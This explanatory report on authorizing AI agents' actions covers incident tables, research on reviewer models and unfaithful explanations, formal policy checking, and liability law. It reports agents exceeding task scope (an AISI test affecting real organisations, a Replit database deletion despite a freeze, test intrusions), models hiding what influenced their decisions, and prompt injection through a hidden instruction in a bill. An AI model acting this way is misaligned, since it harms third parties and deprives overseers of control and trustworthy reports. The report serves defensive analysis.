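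The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

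This is one of the few cases in which the number of runs is public. The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, so it wasn't a one-off. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, even if the runs were independent. The figure applies to a model doing offensive security work without its usual safeguards, so it isn't an estimate for a coding assistant or a refund agent.

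### The incidents side by side

The table leaves out cases where a bot only gave a customer false information, such as those at Air Canada and the code editor Cursor, because the bot took no action that needed permission.

| Incident | What made the decision | Other checks, and whether they worked | Fixed rule that would have stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers, April–May 2026 | The support assistant's request, which nothing later refused | Location check: fooled. Address check: broken, by Meta's account. Two-factor login: apparently held | Send reset links only to an address already on the account |
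| Replit database, July 2025 | The acting model | A freeze stated in the chat: failed | Keep the agent out of the live database |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Reportedly the acting model, using its operator's role; Amazon blames the role | Sign-off by two people: did not prevent the change | Give the role no power to delete a live environment |
| Drift data theft, August 2025 | Salesforce's permission check | Approved network addresses: worked at Okta | Accept a token only from approved addresses |
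| False police tip, July 2026 | The acting model | List of banned actions in the prompt: did not cover forms. Police site's spam filter: worked | Block form submissions to real websites |
| Exposed government tokens, disclosed October 2026 | The acting model, then the outside server | Token check: accepted tokens that Claude had found | Let the agent use only tokens issued for its task |
| Four intrusions during tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | The acting model | Network isolation: missing because of an error | Cut the connection to the internet |
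| UK AISI tests, disclosed August 2026 | The acting model | Intended scope of the task: exceeded in nine of 43 runs | Cut the connection to the internet |

The last column is the easiest to fill in and deserves the most suspicion, because anyone can write a rule against a harm that has already happened, and the table doesn't count the legitimate work the rule would have blocked. The case for a rule is stronger if a careful engineer would have written it before the incident. Such an engineer would have separated test data from live data and sent reset links only to known addresses, but probably wouldn't have banned all web forms, because many ordinary tasks require them.

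The collection also lacks the data needed to calculate an error rate for most of these systems. Meta hasn't said how many resets its assistant handled correctly. If it handled two million correctly, the 20,225 wrongful resets would be about 1% of the total, but if it handled only 5,000 correctly, they would be about 80%. A 1% error rate might compare well with a human help desk's, but the owners of the 20,225 stolen accounts would be harmed just as much.

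A very large denominator can also mislead. After finding a fourth intrusion that an earlier, narrower search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would make such intrusions look extremely rare, but a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and far fewer involved a hacking task. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million, so the search also depended on a model's ability to recognise the behaviour.

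Harm is much more likely to become public than a correct decision or an unnecessary refusal. Anthropic's test of auto mode, which blocked most of 52 real overeager actions, is an exception. A shop's agent that wrongly refuses a refund seldom makes the news, so a collection like this one tends to make caution look harmless. It also makes companies that search their records and publish the results look worse than those that don't, which is partly why Anthropic's models account for half the rows.

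The causes of the two most disputed cases remain uncertain. Meta and Amazon each blamed access controls, while much of the press blamed the AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, includes both Amazon's denial and the press reports it disputes. Deciding which explanation is right would require the assistant's instructions, the permissions in force and a record of each check, and neither company has published those.

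## What a record of the decision can prove

Suppose the shop's records show that its agent paid a customer $750, and an auditor is checking whether it should have. The auditor may want to know what the system decided, why, or what it would have decided in other cases, such as the same claim from a different customer. A record that shows one of these may not show the others.

A policy engine's record need only contain the request, the version of the rules in force, the rule that matched and the result. A reviewer model's record contains the transcript the model read, its verdict and, in some designs, a written reason.

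| Auditor's question | Policy engine's record | Reviewer model's record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system decide? | The request and the result | The transcript and the verdict |
| Why? | The matching rule, which produced the result | A written reason, which may not have produced the verdict |
| What would it have decided in other cases? | Anyone with the rules and the facts can work it out | Repeated tests can estimate it |

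Both records can show what the system decided if software outside the acting model writes them. Silverlock warns that text planted to change a model's actions can also change its account of them, so that account can supplement an outside log but not replace it. In his design, each entry identifies the task, the person behind it, the operation, the policy decision and the outcome. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it, because an agent that read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that altered them. The log still has gaps where traffic is encrypted or bypasses the controls, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

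Ordinary logs often contain less than an auditor needs. *Brain API* (2026) poses six questions about a decision and checks which ones an auditor can answer from the record alone. A typical log from software that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time was enough to answer two. It didn't show, for example, what else the system had considered. Brain API's record was enough to answer all six, although its designers also chose the questions. An auditor can recompute the system's choice from that record, which shows that the record is consistent but not that its facts were true.

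### Why a written reason may mislead

When a policy engine's log shows which forbid rule matched, that rule caused the refusal. A reviewer model's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may cite the user's request for a deletion when something else in the transcript led to the verdict.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by planting a thought in the reasoning that three open models write before they answer. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models nearly always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a line telling the model to leave him out, with either a hateful justification or a reasonable-sounding one. Across 50 questions of this kind, the expected name appeared in over 99% of answers without the inserted line and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and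 the justification.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. The models acknowledged the justification in only 1.0% to 17.9% of replies when it was hateful, and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it sounded reasonable. In the other replies, they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

The experiment helps an auditor decide which records to keep, although listing scientists is very different from deciding permissions, and nobody normally plants thoughts in a reviewer. The reasoning before the answer had a large effect on it, while the explanations given afterwards were unreliable. The shop should therefore save what a reviewer writes before its verdict, and not rely on asking it for an explanation later.

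Reasoning that a model writes before deciding can still leave out what influenced the decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries. When the researchers changed only irrelevant labels, such as the supposed author of each summary, both the rankings and the written explanations shifted. A reviewer might likewise approve a request because of a "trusted partner" badge but write only about the request's merits. In the researchers' most effective remedy, the model first notes evidence for each criterion, with quotations, and then scores from those notes without changing them. An auditor can check the quotations against the source, although the model still chooses what to quote.

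Models disclose what influenced them at very different rates depending on the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In the experiment with planted thoughts, the same model acknowledged the hateful justifications in only 5.1% of replies. A shop therefore can't use a disclosure rate from logic puzzles or lists to predict how often its refund reviewer will disclose what influenced it.

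*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint, because a written reason might omit one influence and still correctly describe others. Disclosure is also hard to measure, because researchers often use another model to judge whether the reasoning credits the hint. When the paper compared one such judge with human labels, only 36% of the passages the judge flagged as crediting the hint did so according to the labels.

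Claude Code's reviewer writes out its reasoning only when its first stage leans towards blocking, so some approvals have no written reason. An auditor looking for actions that the reviewer wrongly allowed would therefore have no reasoning to check in many cases.

### Explaining a refusal made by rules

A company that has a model explain its fixed rules can lose some of their clarity. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 models the rules and the details of refused requests from seven rule systems, including US benefit programmes. One family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation included only the assets. This reason was correct, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

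Arunkumar examined 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for a refusal. In 37% of them, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation mentioned. The five most capable models avoided this problem in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but models that reason before answering often did worse when there were four or more independent reasons.

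The same thing could happen at the shop if a customer asks for $750 back on an order that is 100 days old, and the rules limit both the refund amount and the age of the order. If the explanation covers only the amount, the customer may ask for $400 and be refused again. Software can avoid this by working out from the rules which changes would reverse the decision.

### Running the decision again

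An auditor can also change one detail of a request and see whether the answer changes, which is easy with a policy engine because it is deterministic. Microsoft's *Keep policy evaluation deterministic and out of LLM control loops* (2026), a design record for its agent-governance software, gives reproducible decisions as a reason for keeping models out of the allow-or-deny step. Microsoft accepts that any nuanced reading of text then has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft the rules. The log must also contain the facts as they stood at the time of the decision, such as an order's status, because they may have changed since.

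A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same transcript can lead to a different verdict, as happened when Yang and colleagues retested Claude Code's reviewer. Auditors may not be able to control this randomness. Arunkumar couldn't adjust the setting for it in the leading commercial models. The developer may also have withdrawn the version that made the original decision.

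Running the reviewer 100 times would still show roughly how often it approves such a request, but not why it approved this one. If the auditor then removes the "trusted partner" badge and runs the reviewer another 100 times, a large change in the approval rate is good evidence that the badge matters. Tapwal and colleagues used the same idea in their experiment. This comparison is a better guide to a model's behaviour than the reason the model writes for its decision.

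### Proving something about every request

Software can answer some questions about fixed rules without trying requests one at a time. For rules written in the Cedar policy language, it turns the rules into logical formulas, and a solver looks for any request that would break a stated property. If the solver proves no such request exists, the result covers requests nobody thought to test.

AWS gives the example of a bulk discount for orders of at least 50 items, except limited-edition products. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only when the order has more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter. If q is the number of items and L means that the order contains a limited-edition product, the two versions are:

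- Old rule: allow if q ≥ 50 and not L
- New rule: allow if q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

The solver first looks for an order that the new rule allows and the old one refuses. Any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items qualifies, and AWS gives an example with 73 items. The solver then looks for an order that the old rule allows and the new one refuses. None exists, because the old rule allows only orders of at least 50 items with no limited-edition products, and the new rule allows all of those. The change therefore only loosens the rule. A tester who tried limited-edition orders of 10 and 300 items would have seen no difference.

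AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the open-source version of this tool, which can also find rules that never have any effect. Torlak (2026) proved in *SymCert* that five analyses used at AWS miss no violations and raise no false alarms, assuming that the solver works correctly. The production version is a separate program, which AWS tests daily against the proved one. When Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, it found redundant or overlapping rules in three.

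Other proofs cover the engine that applies the rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports proofs that the engine always refuses a request if any forbid rule matches or if no permit rule does. The shop could therefore prove that its rules never allow a support agent's refund request for $500 or more. But the proof would cover only the rules. It would not show that the facts in a request are true or that nobody can bypass the engine.

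### What testing can establish

No comparable proof exists for the reviewer models in Claude Code and Codex, so their developers estimate error rates from samples. Anthropic's reviewer missed nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval), even if the 52 cases are typical of those it will review later.

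A system can also pass a test with no failures and still have a fairly high error rate. If its error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Result | Independent cases | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 misses | 52 | About 9% to 30% |
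| No successful attacks | 72 | Up to about 4% |
| No successful attacks | 720 | Up to about 0.4% |
| No successful attacks | 3,000 | Up to about 0.1% |

The middle two rows interpret the same result from Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which 72 scenarios were run ten times each and no attack succeeded. If every run is independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the repeats add little information and the bound is about 4%. We can't tell from this test which bound is right, because with no successful attacks we can't estimate how much outcomes vary within a scenario. Counting scenarios rather than runs is safer. Arunkumar did something equivalent by asking for five explanations of each refusal but treating the refusal as the independent unit.

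To show that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 different scenarios with no successful attacks. Software can generate that many synthetic attacks, but real overeager actions are much harder to collect. The 0.1% bound holds only if future cases resemble the sample, which is unlikely if an attacker is searching for a weakness.

### Good records of bad decisions

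A rule can be wrong even if the log is perfect. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule takes precedence, so no gold customer can get a refund under the first. The log would accurately record the second rule as the reason for each denial. Automated analysis can detect the conflict, but somebody has to decide which rule the shop meant. If the shop had mistyped a $500 limit as $5,000, there might be no conflict to detect, but the log would help it find every payment made under the mistake.

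A model's written reason can reveal context that a rule log lacks. When Codex's reviewer approved actions it had rated as poorly authorized, it usually noted that they were small or reversible. Those remarks may not fully explain the approvals, but they gave researchers a pattern to check against the reviewer's ratings. A log entry reading "allow" would have given them much less to investigate.

OpenAI (2026) makes a similar case for detailed logs in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but security staff still have to work out what the user wanted. Codex can also log the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. Most of this information is context rather than a model's explanation of itself, so a company can keep it whichever component makes the decision. The shop could save a customer's message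 even though its refund rule doesn't use the message.

Keeping that context creates a privacy risk, since prompts and messages may contain personal information. Silverlock argues that useful logs don't need to capture all of it. Logging less is easier with a policy engine, because an auditor can reproduce its decision from a few fields. To re-examine a reviewer model's decision properly, the auditor needs the transcript the model read.

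### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Under Article 19, providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require a record of why a model made a decision, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to explain the decision.

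These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, including hiring, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in a 2026 amendment, partly because technical standards were late. An ordinary refund agent or coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

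The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and the amended AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, leaves it unaffected. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. A decision about an $80 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a refusal of credit could be. A policy engine's refusal is automated too, so using fixed rules doesn't avoid Article 22, but they make the logic much easier to explain.

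Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when a person takes part in the decision, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. Under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems are postponed until December 2027. In practice, people may have little chance to use the right until then.

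## Who is liable when the wrong action was allowed

A customer who loses money because an AI agent did the wrong thing will usually want compensation. Courts have decided very few such cases, so lawyers mostly reason from older law on agency, contracts and negligence. The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that only gave information.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's real policy, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt paid full price both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had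 used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted all five. He saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or have to check the chatbot's answer against a second page.

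Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

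The ruling carries little formal weight because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal is an online body that hears certain claims worth up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't establish what care a company must take with a language model. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant text, so a company that produced clear terms might do better.

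The case is still useful for comparing designs, because Air Canada's staff, not the chatbot, controlled the money. The staff applied the written policy correctly when they refused the refund, but the airline had to pay anyway because of what the chatbot had told Moffatt. A policy engine in front of the payment system would also have blocked the refund and left the airline with the same liability.

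In April 2025, a support bot at the code editor Cursor made the opposite mistake, inventing a restriction instead of a benefit. Users had noticed that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one emailed support, the bot falsely replied that a subscription now covered only one device. Other users believed the reply and complained online, and some cancelled. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, refunded the original user and promised to label emails written by AI. The dispute ended without a ruling. Because the bot hadn't promised customers anything, they had little to claim, and Cursor probably suffered the larger loss.

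### A discount the shop never allowed

Suppose the shop's support bot offers a customer 60% off a $500 coffee machine, although its system prompt limits discounts to 10%. The customer accepts in the chat. The checkout software enforces the 10% limit and charges $450 instead of the promised $200. Whether the shop owes the customer the $250 difference depends partly on whether the bot could commit the shop to the lower price.

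Under the law of agency, an employee can sometimes commit an employer to more than the employer allowed. This can happen through apparent authority, which exists when a customer reasonably believes that someone may act for a company, and that belief comes from something the company did, such as putting the person at its sales desk. A private instruction to offer discounts of no more than 10% doesn't protect the company from a customer who had no way of knowing about it.

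This doctrine doesn't fit bots well, because a legal agent is a person or organisation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US common law, treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. A court could apply apparent authority to the bot by analogy, or it could treat the bot's words as the shop's own. The second may be worse for the shop, because the shop could no longer argue that its representative had exceeded their authority.

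US statutes allow programs to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it, and one can form a contract with a human customer. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

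These laws defeat the argument that no human at the shop agreed to the sale, but they don't settle whether the shop must honour the 60%. The uniform act leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, and E-SIGN leaves open when a program's action is attributable to its owner. The uniform act helps a customer who makes a mistake, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. It has no similar provision for a business whose program made the mistake.

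The customer can argue that the shop chose the bot, profited from its sales and could have tested it, whereas the customer couldn't see the system prompt. The shop can reply that it is liable only if the customer reasonably believed the offer. Shops sometimes sell coffee machines at 60% off, but they don't sell them for $1. Contract law also excuses a party from some of its own mistakes if the other side knew or should have known about them. The journalists who gave the vending machine forged board papers could hardly claim to have believed the resulting prices.

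A customer who received the 60% offer without asking for it therefore has a fairly strong case, while one who invented a manager's approval to get it has a weak case and may have committed fraud. The legal test depends on how the customer behaved, which a tool call containing only an amount doesn't record.

The shop could state in the chat that only discounts shown at checkout are valid. That would make it harder for the customer to argue that they reasonably believed the chat's offer, but Air Canada lost even though the correct policy was one click away. It would be more reliable to have software generate each discount offer and insert it into the chat, and to block the model from writing one itself, so that the promise and the payment follow the same rule.

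### The user's permission and the platform's

Customers also send their own agents to shops that may not want them. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. The assistant therefore had its users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity also chose not to send websites a label identifying the assistant, which Amazon could have used to block it.

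Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform may revoke another company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but the appeals court put it on hold.

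Three Ninth Circuit appeal judges then lifted the injunction on 4 August, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). They concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them. The federal statute punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which means a person or an organisation, and the judges considered the assistant a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but they never communicate with Amazon's servers.

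Amazon replied that the assistant works autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. That reasonably describes how the assistant chooses its next step. But the statute is mainly criminal, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users liable for helping Perplexity break in. They distinguished the Facebook case partly because the court there had assumed that Power Ventures gained access and had mostly analysed whether it had permission.

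The judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't gained access, so they didn't need to ask whether access was authorized or decide whether the user's permission outweighs the platform's. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the assistant does, and whether a company that controlled its assistant more closely might count as entering the site. They noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could presumably ban shopping agents in those terms and close the accounts of customers who use them, leaving those customers to bear the consequences.

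Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In that ruling, the judges had considered only whether Amazon's chance of winning was high enough to justify an early injunction, and they sent the case back to the district court to decide the remaining issues.

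### When an agent's payment counts as authorized

Under the reasoning that helped Perplexity, the assistant is a tool and the user is the one acting. A bank may therefore treat any payment the assistant makes as the user's own, which could hurt the user.

In the US, liability for transfers from consumers' bank accounts depends mainly on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card or login promptly usually loses no more than $50. But if the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority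 they were given.

Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank login and asks it to pay an $80 electricity bill, and the agent mistakenly pays $800. The customer will struggle to recover the money from the bank, because either the customer started the transfer, using the agent as a tool, or the company behind the agent started it with a login the customer had supplied. The customer would have to ask the electricity supplier for the money back or claim against the agent's developer.

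Liability is less clear if a criminal hides an instruction in the emailed bill and the agent sends the $800 to the criminal's account. The customer can argue that the criminal started the transfer and never had permission to use the login. The bank can answer that the agent made the payment, using a login the customer had willingly given it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told banks that a transfer is unauthorized if a criminal tricks a consumer into revealing a login and then uses it. Here the criminal tricks the software and never learns the login. The customer's position seems fairer, since they never meant to give a stranger any power over the account, but the regulation was not written with this situation in mind.

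The test for credit cards is slightly different. Under Regulation Z, a use is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized use. Because apparent authority counts, a cardholder who let an agent shop freely with a saved card may find it harder to dispute one of its purchases.

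An agent that signs in with the customer's username and password also leaves the bank in Amazon's position. The bank may not know that an agent is using the login, so it can't give the agent a lower limit or block it without also blocking the customer. A separate token for the agent would solve much of this. If the token allowed one payment of up to $100 to the electricity supplier, the bank's software would refuse both $800 transfers, and the customer and the bank would have no loss to dispute.

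### Whether the design changes who pays

In disputes over promises and payments, a court asks what the customer reasonably believed or what authority the account holder gave. This test is nearly the same whether a model or a policy engine approved the action. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

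The design matters more in negligence, where the claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A well-known formula comes from the US judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the shop lets a model decide whether to change the email address on a customer's account. It handles 50,000 requests a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them, so 50 customers lose control of their accounts. At an average of $400 each, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. If a fixed check against a phone number already on file would prevent nearly all of it for $5,000 a year, leaving out the check looks careless. But the burden also includes the cost of helping honest customers whom the check locks out. If that added $25,000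 a year, the burden would exceed the expected loss, and the shop would not be careless under the formula to rely on the model, although it might then look for a cheaper check.

Installing a policy engine doesn't prove that a company took care. If someone mistypes a limit, the claimant can use the engine's log as clear evidence of the mistake. Meta attributed the Instagram takeovers to a software bug, which would not by itself be a defence either.

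When a reviewer model allowed the action, the claimant cannot point to a faulty line of code and must show that relying on the model for that action was unreasonable. The developer's documents may help the claimant do so. Anthropic advises using written deny-rules for the most dangerous commands, so a company that left those commands to the reviewer would struggle to claim that it did not know the risk. For routine commands, the company could argue that replacing hurried human approval with the model was the more careful choice, because auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands in Anthropic's study than the human testers did.

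So in negligence, too, the design mainly affects what each side can prove. Under strict liability, where a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, even a good record of care may not help. Two model bills for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, treat such evidence differently. Under the product liability bill (2026), courts would consider human control, security protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model was defective. Developers and deployers could share liability, and a frontier developer couldn't use a contract to pass its own share to a business customer. The other bill would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence, defect or a lack of human control. An external policy engine could help a defendant under the first bill, but under the second it would help only by preventing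 the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes a form of strict liability for defective software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove a defect, but a court can presume one if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which gives developers a reason to keep good logs. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. It might apply if a coding agent destroyed someone's family photographs, but it would not apply to a wrongly refused refund.

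Insurance may not cover the gap. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would seldom cover a wrong refund anyway. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. On those terms, the policy would not pay out if a reviewer missed only as many overeager actions as its tests predicted, and the company using it would have to budget for those errors itself.

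Several US politicians want AI developers to bear more liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

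The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors had released by December, would make developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If Congress passed it, someone harmed by an agent might be able to claim against the company that trained the model as well as the business that deployed it. The two companies would then have a reason to argue over whether the action was unintended, or whether the business had given the agent permission to take it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the draft as one of the two strongest federal proposals so far. The sponsors' earlier outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for developers of the most advanced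 models, with states free to adopt stronger rules.

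## Conditions under which a model's approval could be enough

Under Learned Hand's formula, a company can rely on a fallible check when a better one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Some engineers reject that trade-off for authorization and think a model should never have the final say on an action.

### The argument for "never"

Their argument has two premises: authorization needs a guaranteed answer, and a language model can't give one. They conclude that no model should decide.

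*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* argues that authorization must be deterministic and finished before the model receives any data, so that the model works only with material the user is entitled to see. Microsoft's design record of March 2026 adds that the check must be fast and keep working when other systems fail, because it runs before every action. A reviewer model adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and its answer may depend on the wording of a prompt or on whether an outside service is available.

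Celebi supports the second premise by conjecturing that, for every mechanism that makes authorization decisions through a language model, some way of framing requests leads it to allow more violations than plain wording would. A model's output depends on its whole input, so some wording should make approval more likely.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. A model that refused everything would be a trivial exception, so the conjecture can hold only for models that approve some requests. In Celebi's own experiment, a reviewer model let no violations through, but this is weak evidence against the conjecture because the agent it checked rarely attempted any. The reviewer and the agent also both ran on GPT-5.4. Even if the conjecture is true, the harmful framing might be very hard to find or have only a tiny effect.

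The second premise doesn't need the conjecture, however, since OpenAI itself expects no deterministic guarantees from its reviewer.

### Who can give a guarantee

The first premise is harder to defend because it would rule out people too. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, and a shop that accepts a manager's approval for a $750 refund already relies on someone who might be wrong. A defender of "never" could reply that the shop can question the manager and dismiss one who is careless. That accountability is a good reason to prefer a person for some decisions, but it doesn't make the manager's answer any more certain.

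Fixed rules do provide a guarantee, but only that software will apply the rules as written. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies software can guarantee, using the example of an assistant that sends email and money under three policies:

- It must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day.
- It must send nothing after the user withdraws permission.
- It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.

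Software can enforce the first two exactly by keeping a running total and recording the withdrawal. The third requires judging whether a message contains personal information, and Ray assumes that whatever does the judging will sometimes be wrong.

The company could guarantee that the assistant follows the third policy by making the policy stricter and blocking all email to people outside the list. This would require no judgement, but the assistant could no longer send those people harmless messages either. Software can likewise refuse every action that the rules don't cover. Someone therefore has to judge such cases only if the company is unwilling to accept the drawbacks of refusing them all.

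Some designs still rely on a fallible judge, whether a person or a model. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that no formal policy language yet exists for rules about natural language, and concludes that risk assessment and human review remain necessary. Fokou's *PARALLAX* (2026) argues that agents that think must never act, but its design still includes a reviewer model. The agent's model can only propose actions. Written rules check each proposal first, followed by pattern-matching and a small classifier. A separate language model then evaluates unclear cases, up to 100 times a day by default. When it can't settle a case with confidence, the system asks the user and refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes.

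The argument that a model should never have the final say works best where software can guarantee the right answer without blocking too much legitimate work. In other cases, every available approver can be wrong, whether or not it is a model.

### Treating an agent like an employee

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI are more ambitious and want agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees". In April 2026 they placed this in the "far future", though they added in a footnote that this might mean as soon as late 2026. They acknowledge that their current reviewer sacrifices determinism for expressivity, the ability to consider circumstances that no rule describes.

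Companies depend on employees' judgement, but they also use software to limit what employees can do. A support clerk with a $500 refund limit has the final say on refunds up to that amount and cannot approve larger ones. An AI agent with the clerk's permissions would be in the same position.

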